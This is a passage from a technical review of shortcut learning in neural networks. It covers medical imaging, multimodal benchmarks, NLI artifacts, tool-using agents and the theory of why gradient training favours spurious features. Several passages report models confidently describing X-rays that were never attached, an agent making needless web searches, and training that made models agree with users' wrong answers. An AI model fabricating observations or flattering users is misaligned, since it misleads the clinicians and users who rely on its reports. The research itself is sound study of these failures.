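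Diagnostic networks may make little use of the information about race that they encode. Sutariya and Petersen describe earlier work by Glocker and colleagues, who found that these networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet and never on X-rays. Other researchers had found that standard models missed disease more often in Black patients, but such gaps tend to disappear after controlling for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

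Unequal errors can also arise without a racial shortcut. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports no significant racial difference in AUC in any of 299 models. But hospitals need a cut-off to turn a model's scores into yes-or-no answers, and using the same one for all patients produced false-positive rates that differed significantly by race in 259 of the models on one hospital's data and 140 on another's. The difference also appeared in all 13 models built on an image encoder with random weights, which had learned nothing about race. A learned racial shortcut is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though patients still get the extra false alarms.

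*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports that, in three image encoders, how strongly a patient's age, race and sex were encoded did not predict how vulnerable that patient was to information leakage. The evidence so far suggests that measuring what a model encodes is a poor substitute for measuring its errors.

### Answering without the image

General-purpose models that accept text and images can find shortcuts in the wording of a question. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 175 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark based on the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Clinicians agreed that each required its image, and many consisted of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Each question had five options, so random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

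| Accuracy | With image | Without image | Without image, options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 33.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

GPT-4o scored below chance because it often refused to answer without the image. The benchmark counted these refusals as wrong, although refusing was arguably the best response.

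Much of the useful information was in the incorrect answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four incorrect options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20.0%. If the model had memorized the correct answers, it should still have chosen them, unless it recognized each question by its options. With the image, the same change raised accuracy to 90.9%, so the model was getting some information from the image.

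The researchers also swapped the images in 40 questions so that a formerly wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%. They take this as evidence of brittle associations between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, without telling the models. Four leading models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. This somewhat overstates how well they did without the images, because it includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and about 44% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy but only 57% of its margin over chance.

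Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, although the radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions in the same format.

This result shows a fault in the benchmark. A text-only model can use only the text, so many of the answers must be predictable from it. A model could therefore score highly on such a benchmark either by reading X-rays or by learning how the questions are written. The result does not show that the multimodal models ignore X-rays when they have them, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that.

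To fix this, the researchers deleted every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell to 15.4%. The fall exaggerates the problem because the procedure also deletes many sound questions. Three models guessing independently would get about half of the questions right between them. The score is below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that the remaining questions are unusually hard or misleading for these models.

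The models are part of the problem too, because they rarely pointed out that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues asked 200 questions about images that they had not attached, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed. Every model tested confidently described visual details in more than 60% of its answers on average. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent images, with a note saying that one image was attached. Its answers leaned towards disease and included heart attacks and melanoma. Models pointed out missing images more often in ordinary chat interfaces than through programming interfaces, but adding a similar note largely removed the difference. Newer models have since replaced these, and their rates may differ. A hospital system built on a model with this fault could produce a detailed and plausible report for an X-ray that had failed to upload.

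## Which shortcuts do language models take?

The wording of a medical question can give away its answer, and researchers had found the same fault years earlier in text-only benchmarks. The best-studied case is natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels: entailment (the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise), contradiction (definitely false) or neutral (might be true).

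### Clues in the hypothesis

Researchers built SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for this task, by showing crowd workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis for each label. SNLI's instructions gave the example of two dogs running through a field. The entailed hypothesis mentioned animals outdoors, the neutral one had puppies running to catch a stick, and the contradiction had the pets sitting on a couch.

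*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found signs that workers used quick methods to write hypotheses. For entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one ("dog" with "animal") or deleted words from the premise. For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose or an adjective. For contradictions, they used words like "nobody" or described someone sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many premises described dogs.

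A simple text classifier trained and tested on the hypotheses alone labelled 67% of SNLI's test examples correctly and about 53% of MultiNLI's. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

They then divided the test examples into easy ones, which this classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. That gap suggests that the model relied on clues in the hypothesis, though the hard examples may be harder for other reasons too. A model that used only the classifier's clues would have scored close to zero on the hard examples, so the full model also got a lot of information from the premises.

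Deleting the easy examples from the training set would not solve the problem. If every contradiction containing "no" were removed, the word would become a clue to the other two labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels.

### The same words in a different order

Hiding the premise cannot reveal a shortcut that uses both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models predicted entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It wrongly gives the same answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

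The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. The word-overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a leading language model of the time, all did well on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS, they were almost always right when the answer was entailment, but when it was not, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swapped the subject and object.

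Training on MultiNLI did little to push the models toward a better rule, because 2,158 of its examples fit the overlap rule and only 261 break it. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could classify them correctly with another shortcut.

The models' inductive biases also affected the results. SPINN, which receives each sentence's grammatical structure as part of its input, did better than two of the other models on some of the rule-breaking pairs despite having the same training data. BERT probably did not fail for lack of grammatical knowledge, since it did well on separate tests of subject-verb agreement. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data made the failures less severe.

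### Choosing a warrant

Another benchmark tests whether a model can find the unstated assumption, or warrant, that links a reason to a claim. For example, the reason might be that cyclists can use a new riverside path, and the claim that the city does not need to widen its bridge. Given the warrants "The path crosses the river" and "The path does not cross the river", the model should choose the first, because the claim follows only if the path crosses the river.

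*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced the benchmark and concluded that a system could not solve it just by looking at the words. Niven and Kao (2018) cast doubt on this in *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12*. A system needs the claim to reason out which of the two warrants is right, because the other warrant supports the opposite claim. Yet hiding the claims from their system, which scored 64.4%, lowered its accuracy relatively little.

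The same property of the task makes it possible to cancel cues in the warrants. If the claim becomes "The city should widen its bridge", the right answer switches to the other warrant. A rule that looks only at the warrants gives the same answer in both cases, so it is right in exactly one of them. On a dataset containing both versions of every argument, it must score 50%, whatever words it relies on. The 2017 paper had tried adding such mirrored arguments to the training data, and its neural models then did no better than guessing. In hindsight, that was a sign that the models had been relying on cues in the warrants.

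Niven and Kao showed in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019) that performance can drop to random guessing, which is 50% here, once the superficial cues are removed, according to *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2023).

Qi and colleagues found that when a prompt reversed the usual meaning of a relation, so that "x, has part, y" meant that y has a part called x, GPT-4 still tended to choose the usual meaning. It scored well below chance and worse than smaller models, although larger models do not always do worse.

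### Sentence structure as a cue

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models associate the grammatical structure of a prompt with a subject area. They gave each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a book's author, its own sequence of parts of speech. One sentence about countries was "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 such examples, then tested them on facts written in the sentence pattern of a different subject.

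The models completed about 93% of the facts correctly with the familiar pattern and about 42% with another subject's pattern, an average drop of 51 percentage points. The drop was large in all six models (three sizes, each with and without instruction tuning).

The experiment shows that the models learned to associate sentence patterns with subjects, but this may not have been a mistake. The sentences were deliberately vague, so the pattern was often the best available clue to which fact the model should supply. For example, Toronto is only one of many things associated with Ontario.

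The models seem to have relied on the meaning of words as well as grammar. When Shaib and colleagues replaced words with random ones of the same part of speech, accuracy was at most 28%, even with the familiar pattern. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they used synonyms instead.

The researchers then tested larger models on prompts from FlanV2, a public collection of training instructions. They reworded the prompts with synonyms and asked the models to classify the sentiment of short messages. GPT-4o scored 69% with templates that counted as familiar and 36% with the others, while GPT-4o-mini scored 100% and 44%. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% with both kinds.

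Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they could not confirm that these models had trained on FlanV2. The comparison also has a selection problem, because a template counted as familiar for a given message if the model had already answered correctly with it. Pairs of template and message selected this way would probably do better after rewording even if the model had never linked structure to subject.

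### Searching the web for no reason

Shortcuts can also affect which actions a model takes before answering. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model that could search the web and run Python code. The training data were 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 math problems, for which code helps. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

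In each training run, the researchers added one cue to every factual question. They then gave the agent math problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often the agent searched the web on problems from DeepMath, which also supplied the training problems, and from the easier GSM8K.

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
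| Label naming a web index as the source | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Tag reading "REFERENCE" | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

A test of final answers could easily miss this. The agent's accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web-index label and 84.4% without it, although the label caused the agent to search on 39% more of the problems.

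Adding programming-related cues to the math problems caused little needless use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence. During training, the agent improved from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly improved at math, so it may not have learned a habit of using Python that a cue could trigger. This explanation is based on comparing only two tools, with one training run per condition.

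The cue's meaning mattered as well. When the researchers added the programming cues to the factual questions instead, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. The agent therefore associated some cues with searching more readily than others, and the strongest cues already suggested looking something up.

The correlation also had to be strong. The answer-tag instruction raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points when all training examples with it were factual questions, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and not at all when 70% were.

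To discourage needless searches, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary. With $k$ unnecessary calls, the reward became

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} - 0.5k,$$

so a correct answer after two needless searches earned nothing. Searches on math problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue, and math accuracy did not suffer. But Yang and colleagues report results for this reward only on math problems. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would do equally well on them, so the results do not show that it still searched when it needed to.

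### The "ambiance" rule

Further training might remove a shortcut that a model has already learned, or entrench it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this with restaurant reviews. They trained models to predict ratings, using only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative reviews that did not. The test reviews reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on mentions of ambiance would get them wrong.

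The researchers then applied consistency training, which encourages a model to give similar answers across related prompts or repeated attempts. In most of their seven methods, the model labels new examples and then trains on its own labels. Consistency training had no systematic effect on the ambiance rule, weakening it in 50% of 173 runs. The paper's title fits another of their experiments better, in which the same methods usually made models more likely to agree with a user's wrong answers.

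Two methods that directly train the model to treat paired prompts alike had larger average effects, but in opposite directions. Matching the model's outputs across each pair reduced reliance on the rule by 13.2 percentage points, while matching its internal activations increased it by 9.5 points. With only 20 runs per method, neither result was statistically significant.

Self-consistency is unlikely to help much here, because a model that always relies on the word "ambiance" is already consistent. The labels it gives to new reviews will follow the same rule, so they contain no evidence that the designers wanted it to judge the whole review.

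### Artifact, rule or memorized answer?

An artifact in a benchmark is different from a rule in a model, though discussions of shortcuts often confuse the two. The hypothesis-only classifier revealed an artifact. Yang and colleagues changed the cue without changing the right answer, which let them identify a rule in a model. Memorization is different from both, because a model that has stored particular questions and their answers will fail on new questions, even if those contain the same artifacts.

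In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined all three possibilities for CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. To rule out memorized answers, they generated 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on these and between 94.1% and 95.2% on the published sets, so memorization explains little of its performance.

The questions contained many artifacts. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) trained on surface features, such as the presence of certain words and the first two probabilities in the question, scored 86.8%, not far below the 93.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning turned on. One type of question is about collider bias, a misleading correlation that comes from selecting cases by a shared effect. In these questions, the answer depends only on whether the question asks if one thing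 affects another or does *not* affect it.

Clarke and colleagues think that leading models have probably learned such patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. A formal solution needs the background conditions and the description of which variables cause which, but when the researchers deleted both, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted numbers needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

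These results show that the models can often answer without a full causal analysis, but not that they learned CLadder's artifacts. A sensible guess may often be enough, for example that a treatment works if treated patients recover more often. The scores for individual question types also count against the researchers' explanation:

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
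| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 69.7% |
| What would have happened otherwise | 48.6% | 93.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than the random forest on collider bias, where a model that had learned the program's artifacts should have done best because the shortcut is simplest and always works. It did very well on questions about what would have happened otherwise, for which the surface features were useless. It may still have learned subtler patterns. Four smaller models each scored above 94% after training on 16,000 CLadder questions, so the benchmark evidently contains patterns that the random forest missed.

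## Why does gradient training prefer shortcuts?

In the Waterbirds dataset, the bird predicts the label more reliably than the background does, but networks trained on the dataset still rely partly on the background. So something besides a cue's reliability must affect whether a network uses it.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature agrees with the label. If the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the sign of a feature $z$ points to one of the two classes, the feature's predictivity is

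$$\rho = \Pr[y = \text{sign}(z)].$$

Availability is how easily a network can extract a feature from the input. It has no agreed formula, so the researchers varied properties they expected to affect it, such as the feature's magnitude or how much of an image it covers.

In their basic experiment, each input combined a core feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and a spurious feature that agreed equally often or less. The two features were correlated, so even the statistically best classifier would make some use of the spurious one. The researchers therefore measured how much more a network relied on it than that classifier would. When the features were equally predictive, small networks relied too much on the spurious feature once it had the larger magnitude. With enough magnification, they favored it even when it was less predictive, and deeper networks had a larger bias. On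 images of a colored circle and a colored square, a ResNet-18 similarly relied too much on the circle's color when the circle was larger, even if the square's color predicted the label better.

The researchers also edited the images in Waterbirds. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background and removing the background's color all raised accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background. These edits did not change how often the background matched the label, so the improvement must come from changes in availability.

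A feature's availability and its correlation with the label are not perfectly separable in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a spurious feature's measured availability rose as its correlation with the label strengthened.

### A worked example

A linear model with two inputs is enough to show how magnitude can beat reliability. Let $a$ be a spurious attribute, $+1$ or $-1$, that equals the label $y$ with probability $p$. The input is

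$$x = (c\,y,\; s\,a), \qquad c = 1,\; s = 3,\; p = 0.95.$$

The first coordinate is the core feature and perfectly determines the label. The constants $c$ and $s$ are the magnitudes of the two features. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analyze an example of the same form in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

The model computes $f(x) = w_1 c\,y + w_2 s\,a$ and predicts the sign of the result. Its loss on an example is the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right:

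$$m = \begin{cases} c\,w_1 + s\,w_2 & \text{if } a = y,\\ c\,w_1 - s\,w_2 & \text{if } a = -y.\end{cases}$$

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. With both weights at zero, every margin is zero and every example pulls equally hard. Since $ya$ averages $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, the direction of the first step is

$$-\nabla L(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[y\,x] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(c,\; s(2p-1)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1,\; 2.7).$$

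After a step of size $\eta$, the margins are

$$\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(c^2 + s^2(2p-1)\big) = 4.55\,\eta \quad \text{if } a = y, \qquad \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(c^2 - s^2(2p-1)\big) = -3.55\,\eta \quad \text{if } a = -y.$$

The model now misclassifies every example with $a = -y$, although the core feature alone would classify them all correctly. This happens whenever $s^2(2p-1) > c^2$. The magnitudes are squared because a larger feature gets a larger weight, which then multiplies a larger input. With $s = 3$, the spurious attribute needs to match the label only 56% of the time to outweigh the core feature after the first step. If the two features had equal magnitude, it could not do so at any $p$ below 1.

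*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proves a condition of the same form for a simplified model of wide neural networks. Fazla and Hashemi also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and found that its response to the background alone settled much faster than its response to the bird alone.

What happens with longer training depends on whether the data contain exceptions. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of the maximum-margin solution. This is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. With exceptions present, it must satisfy

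$$c\,w_1 + s\,w_2 \ge 1 \quad \text{and} \quad c\,w_1 - s\,w_2 \ge 1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $c\,w_1 \ge 1$, so the shortest solution is $(1/c,\, 0)$. The spurious feature gets zero weight, and would even if only one training example in a million were an exception.

Getting there takes a very long time, however. The table follows the example with a step size of 0.1.

| Steps | Core part, $c\,w_1$ | Spurious part, $s\,w_2$ | Margin if $a = y$ | Margin if $a = -y$ |
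|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.46 | −0.36 |
| about 230 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 3.70 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.7 | 1.5 | 12.2 | 9.2 |

The model starts to classify the exceptions correctly after about 230 steps. The spurious part levels off at $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx 1.47$, and its share shrinks only because the core part keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, the spurious part is still a quarter of the size of the core part.

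With $p = 1$ there are no exceptions, and only the first constraint remains. The shortest solution is then

$$w = \frac{(c,\, s)}{c^2 + s^2} = (0.1,\; 0.3),$$

which gets 90% of its margin from the spurious feature. A new example with $a = -y$ has a margin of $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, so the model gets it wrong. More training cannot help, because every training example pulls the weights in the same direction.

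Hermann and colleagues found almost no bias in linear models, which is consistent with this because the classes in their data overlapped. When classes overlap, magnifying an input changes how fast a linear model learns but not which classifier minimizes the loss. For wide two-layer networks with a standard nonlinearity (ReLU), Hermann and colleagues derive a lasting bias towards the more available of two equally predictive features. The derivation needs several approximations, and the effect first appears in a ninth derivative, so their experiments are the stronger evidence.

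### Competing explanations

**Simplicity bias** is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple predictive rules before, or instead of, complex ones. If two features are equally predictive, a network should use the simpler one. According to *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that the bias can be extreme enough for a network to rely on the simplest feature alone.

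Researchers do not agree on what counts as simple. Shah and colleagues counted the straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. Others have used the number of parameters needed to learn a feature, or how well a linear classifier can read it from the untrained network. Each feature in the worked example needs one straight boundary, so the two are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' measure. That measure therefore cannot explain why the first training step favors the spurious feature.

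**Gradient starvation** explains why a network might stop learning after finding one good feature. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) point out that an example the network already classifies confidently contributes almost nothing to further training. In the worked example, each training example's effect on the weights is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$. For examples with $a = y$, this factor falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.024 after 230 steps. Those examples also contain the core feature, but the model learns little more from them.

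Formally, feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

where $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to feature $j$ and $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. Strengthening one feature then weakens what the network learns about another that has not changed.

The researchers showed this with a small network and two classes of points in a plane. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not help. If overconfidence causes the problem, penalizing large outputs should reduce it. With such a penalty, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates.

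Nagarajan and colleagues use **statistical and geometric skews** to explain failures in which the core feature is simple and perfectly predictive. A statistical skew is the slow recovery in the worked example, which occurs because so many examples fit the shortcut. To isolate this effect in neural networks, they took image sets in which the spurious feature was unrelated to the label and duplicated the images that fit the shortcut until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not affect the maximum-margin solution, but networks trained on the duplicated sets relied more on the spurious feature.

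A geometric skew affects the maximum-margin solution itself. In real data the core feature is not a single number, and separating more examples by it takes a longer weight vector. It can be cheaper to classify most examples by the spurious feature and use the core features only for the few exceptions. Let $r$ be the length of the shortest core-only solution for the exceptions, divided by the length of the one for all examples. For a spurious feature of magnitude 1, the weight on it satisfies

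$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r = 0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the spurious feature then lowers a margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any example whose margin was 1.

Random noise in the input can have a similar effect. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, added 298 coordinates of noise to a two-feature example with $s = 10$ and $p = 0.9$, and trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. The model classified the training set perfectly, but its accuracy was below 40% when they reversed the correlation, and it was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the data. It had used the spurious feature for most examples and memorized the exceptions by their noise. The long-run result of the worked example therefore holds only if nothing else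 in the input can identify the exceptions.

The two skews have different practical implications. More training should gradually correct a statistical skew but not a geometric one.

**Description length** puts the emphasis on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest message that conveys the training labels. The message has to describe the rule and then correct the rule's errors. If a rule takes $L$ bits to describe and costs $D$ extra bits per label, the total for $N$ examples is $L + ND$. A core rule that is longer but more accurate than a spurious one becomes the cheaper choice when $N$ exceeds

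$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{spurious}}}{D_{\text{spurious}} - D_{\text{core}}}.$$

Suppose the core rule predicts every label correctly but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a rule based on a spurious feature. If the spurious feature matches the label 95% of the time, it leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty per label, so a learner that minimizes total description length switches to the core rule at about 3,500 examples. If the feature matches 99% of the time, the switch comes at about 12,400 examples.

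The researchers tested this with images of handwritten digits that also had a color and a small watermark. The label depended on the digit, color was a simple spurious cue, and the watermark was highly predictive but required memorizing many patterns. With more data, networks switched from relying on color to relying on the digit. In a separate setting with strong watermarks, they switched from the digit to the watermark. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

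The fit is impressive, but the prediction is less independent than it seems, because the researchers estimated a rule's description length from how many examples a network needed to learn it when no other feature was informative. So they showed that learning curves for single features predict which feature a network will use when several are present. Real networks also shifted gradually between features, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

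These explanations are mostly compatible, but they differ on whether more data should help. In the worked example, more data with the same $p$ leaves the average gradient unchanged, so the first 230 steps would go just as badly. The explanations probably differ because the worked example gives the model a ready-made core feature, while a network needs data to learn what a digit looks like.

Limited training time can reverse the benefit of using more distinct examples. When Paren trained transformers for a fixed number of steps to find a complex pattern in bit strings, using more distinct examples sometimes lowered the final accuracy.

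### The optimizer and the step size

If a network's shortcuts depend on the order in which it learns features, changing the optimizer should change its shortcuts. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, with Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 model. In simplified networks, SGD learns the strongest feature first and then the others one by one. Muon rescales each update to be about equally large in every direction it affects, and learns the features simultaneously.

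In one experiment, networks were trained on images of handwritten digits with one added pixel, whose position depended on the digit. Both the digit and the pixel predicted the label perfectly. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the stronger feature, and networks trained with SGD did better than those trained with Muon on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, the SGD networks relied mainly on it, and the Muon networks did better. Earlier papers had argued that SGD's simplicity bias makes it worse than Muon when there are spurious features, but this experiment shows that which optimizer does better depends on how strong the spurious feature is. The comparison used each network's best accuracy at any point in training. Stopping at that point in practice would require test images without the shortcut.

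The learning rate, or step size, also affects how much a network relies on spurious features. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that larger learning rates reduced this reliance, up to the point where training became unstable. The result held for several architectures and datasets, including Waterbirds and a version of the star-and-moon task in which 10% of the training images broke the pattern. Raising the learning rate worked at least as well as adjusting other common settings, such as batch size and weight penalties.

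They suggest that large steps make a network confidently wrong about the exceptions, which then dominate the loss. In the worked example, the 5% of examples with $a = -y$ account for 9% of the total loss after one step of size 0.1. After one step of size 1, they account for 95%, and the next step lowers the weight on the spurious feature. In a linear model this changes only the route to the same solution, but in a deep network it could change which features the network ends up using. In their experiments, networks whose loss was at some point most dominated by exceptions also tended to be the most robust. This correlation supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. If the explanation is right, a large learning rate should not protect against shortcuts when the training data have no exceptions.

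### When the same bias helps

Networks need some bias of this kind to generalize. A model with more parameters than training examples can usually fit them in infinitely many ways, and many of those fits are useless on new data. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that converging to the maximum-margin solution can account for good generalization, because classifiers with large margins provably do well on new examples.

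That guarantee covers new examples from the training distribution. In the worked example with $p = 1$, a classifier that uses only the core feature has a margin of 1, measured as the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. The maximum-margin solution relies mainly on the spurious feature and has a margin of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. The shortcut is therefore the better solution by the same measure that explains why networks generalize.

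The bias also helps when conditions change, if the simplest or strongest feature stays reliable. In Marty and colleagues' experiment with strong watermarks, networks relied most on the digit when they had an intermediate amount of data, too little to make memorizing the watermarks worthwhile. A preference for simple rules also protects against noise. Paren found that transformers coped better with noisy features than plain feedforward networks did, but had more trouble learning complex features. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained with different settings, so architecture may not be the only reason for the difference.

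Dragutinović and colleagues give a clearer case, in which the simple solution is a rule shared by many tasks. Their network had to learn the same mapping between seven input formats and seven output formats, but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. When trained with SGD, it learned one shared rule and got the unseen combinations right. When trained with a simplified version of Muon, it fit the training combinations just as well but failed on the unseen ones.

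Choosing training settings by their error on i.i.d. test data may favor shortcuts. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression in which the target depended only on core features, with spurious features correlated with them. With plenty of data and no regularization (a penalty on large weights), the model learned almost no spurious correlation. But some regularization usually lowers the error on new data from the same distribution. They proved that the amount of regularization that minimizes this error lies in a range where the model uses the spurious features and more regularization increases that use.

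## Do models also learn the right features, and does scale make them use them?

A network that mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird may never have learned what waterbirds look like. Or it may have learned this but give more weight to the background, in which case a small adjustment could correct it.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a simple way to tell these possibilities apart. Most layers of an image network such as ResNet-50 turn an image $x$ into a long list of numbers, $e(x)$, called its representation. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

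$$f(x) = w^\top e(x) + b.$$

If the sum is positive, the network predicts "waterbird". This layer can only add, so it can recognize a bird only if the earlier layers have extracted the relevant information in a usable form.

The experiment on Waterbirds had four steps:

1. Take a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and train all its layers on Waterbirds by ERM.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others, so that $e(x)$ no longer changes.
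3. From a held-out set, take all the images in the smallest group and equally many random images from each of the other three groups. In this balanced set, the background does not predict the label.
4. Train a new last layer on the balanced set. Repeat this with ten random selections and average the weights.

The researchers did the same on three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group. In MultiNLI, the spurious feature is negation words.

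| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Retraining did not change the frozen layers, so they must already have represented the birds well. The original classifier made some use of this information, though not necessarily good use. If it had looked only at the background, it would have scored zero on the worst group.

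In a second test, which needed no retraining, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, and from 38.4% to 94% for a network whose training images included no birds on conflicting backgrounds. Both networks could recognize the birds, but conflicting backgrounds often caused them to misclassify the images.

A new last layer does not always recover the core feature. The researchers also made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, which determined the label, in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still recover the core feature if the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. When the digit did not match the label in 1% of the training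 images, a new last layer could do so for cars and trucks too.

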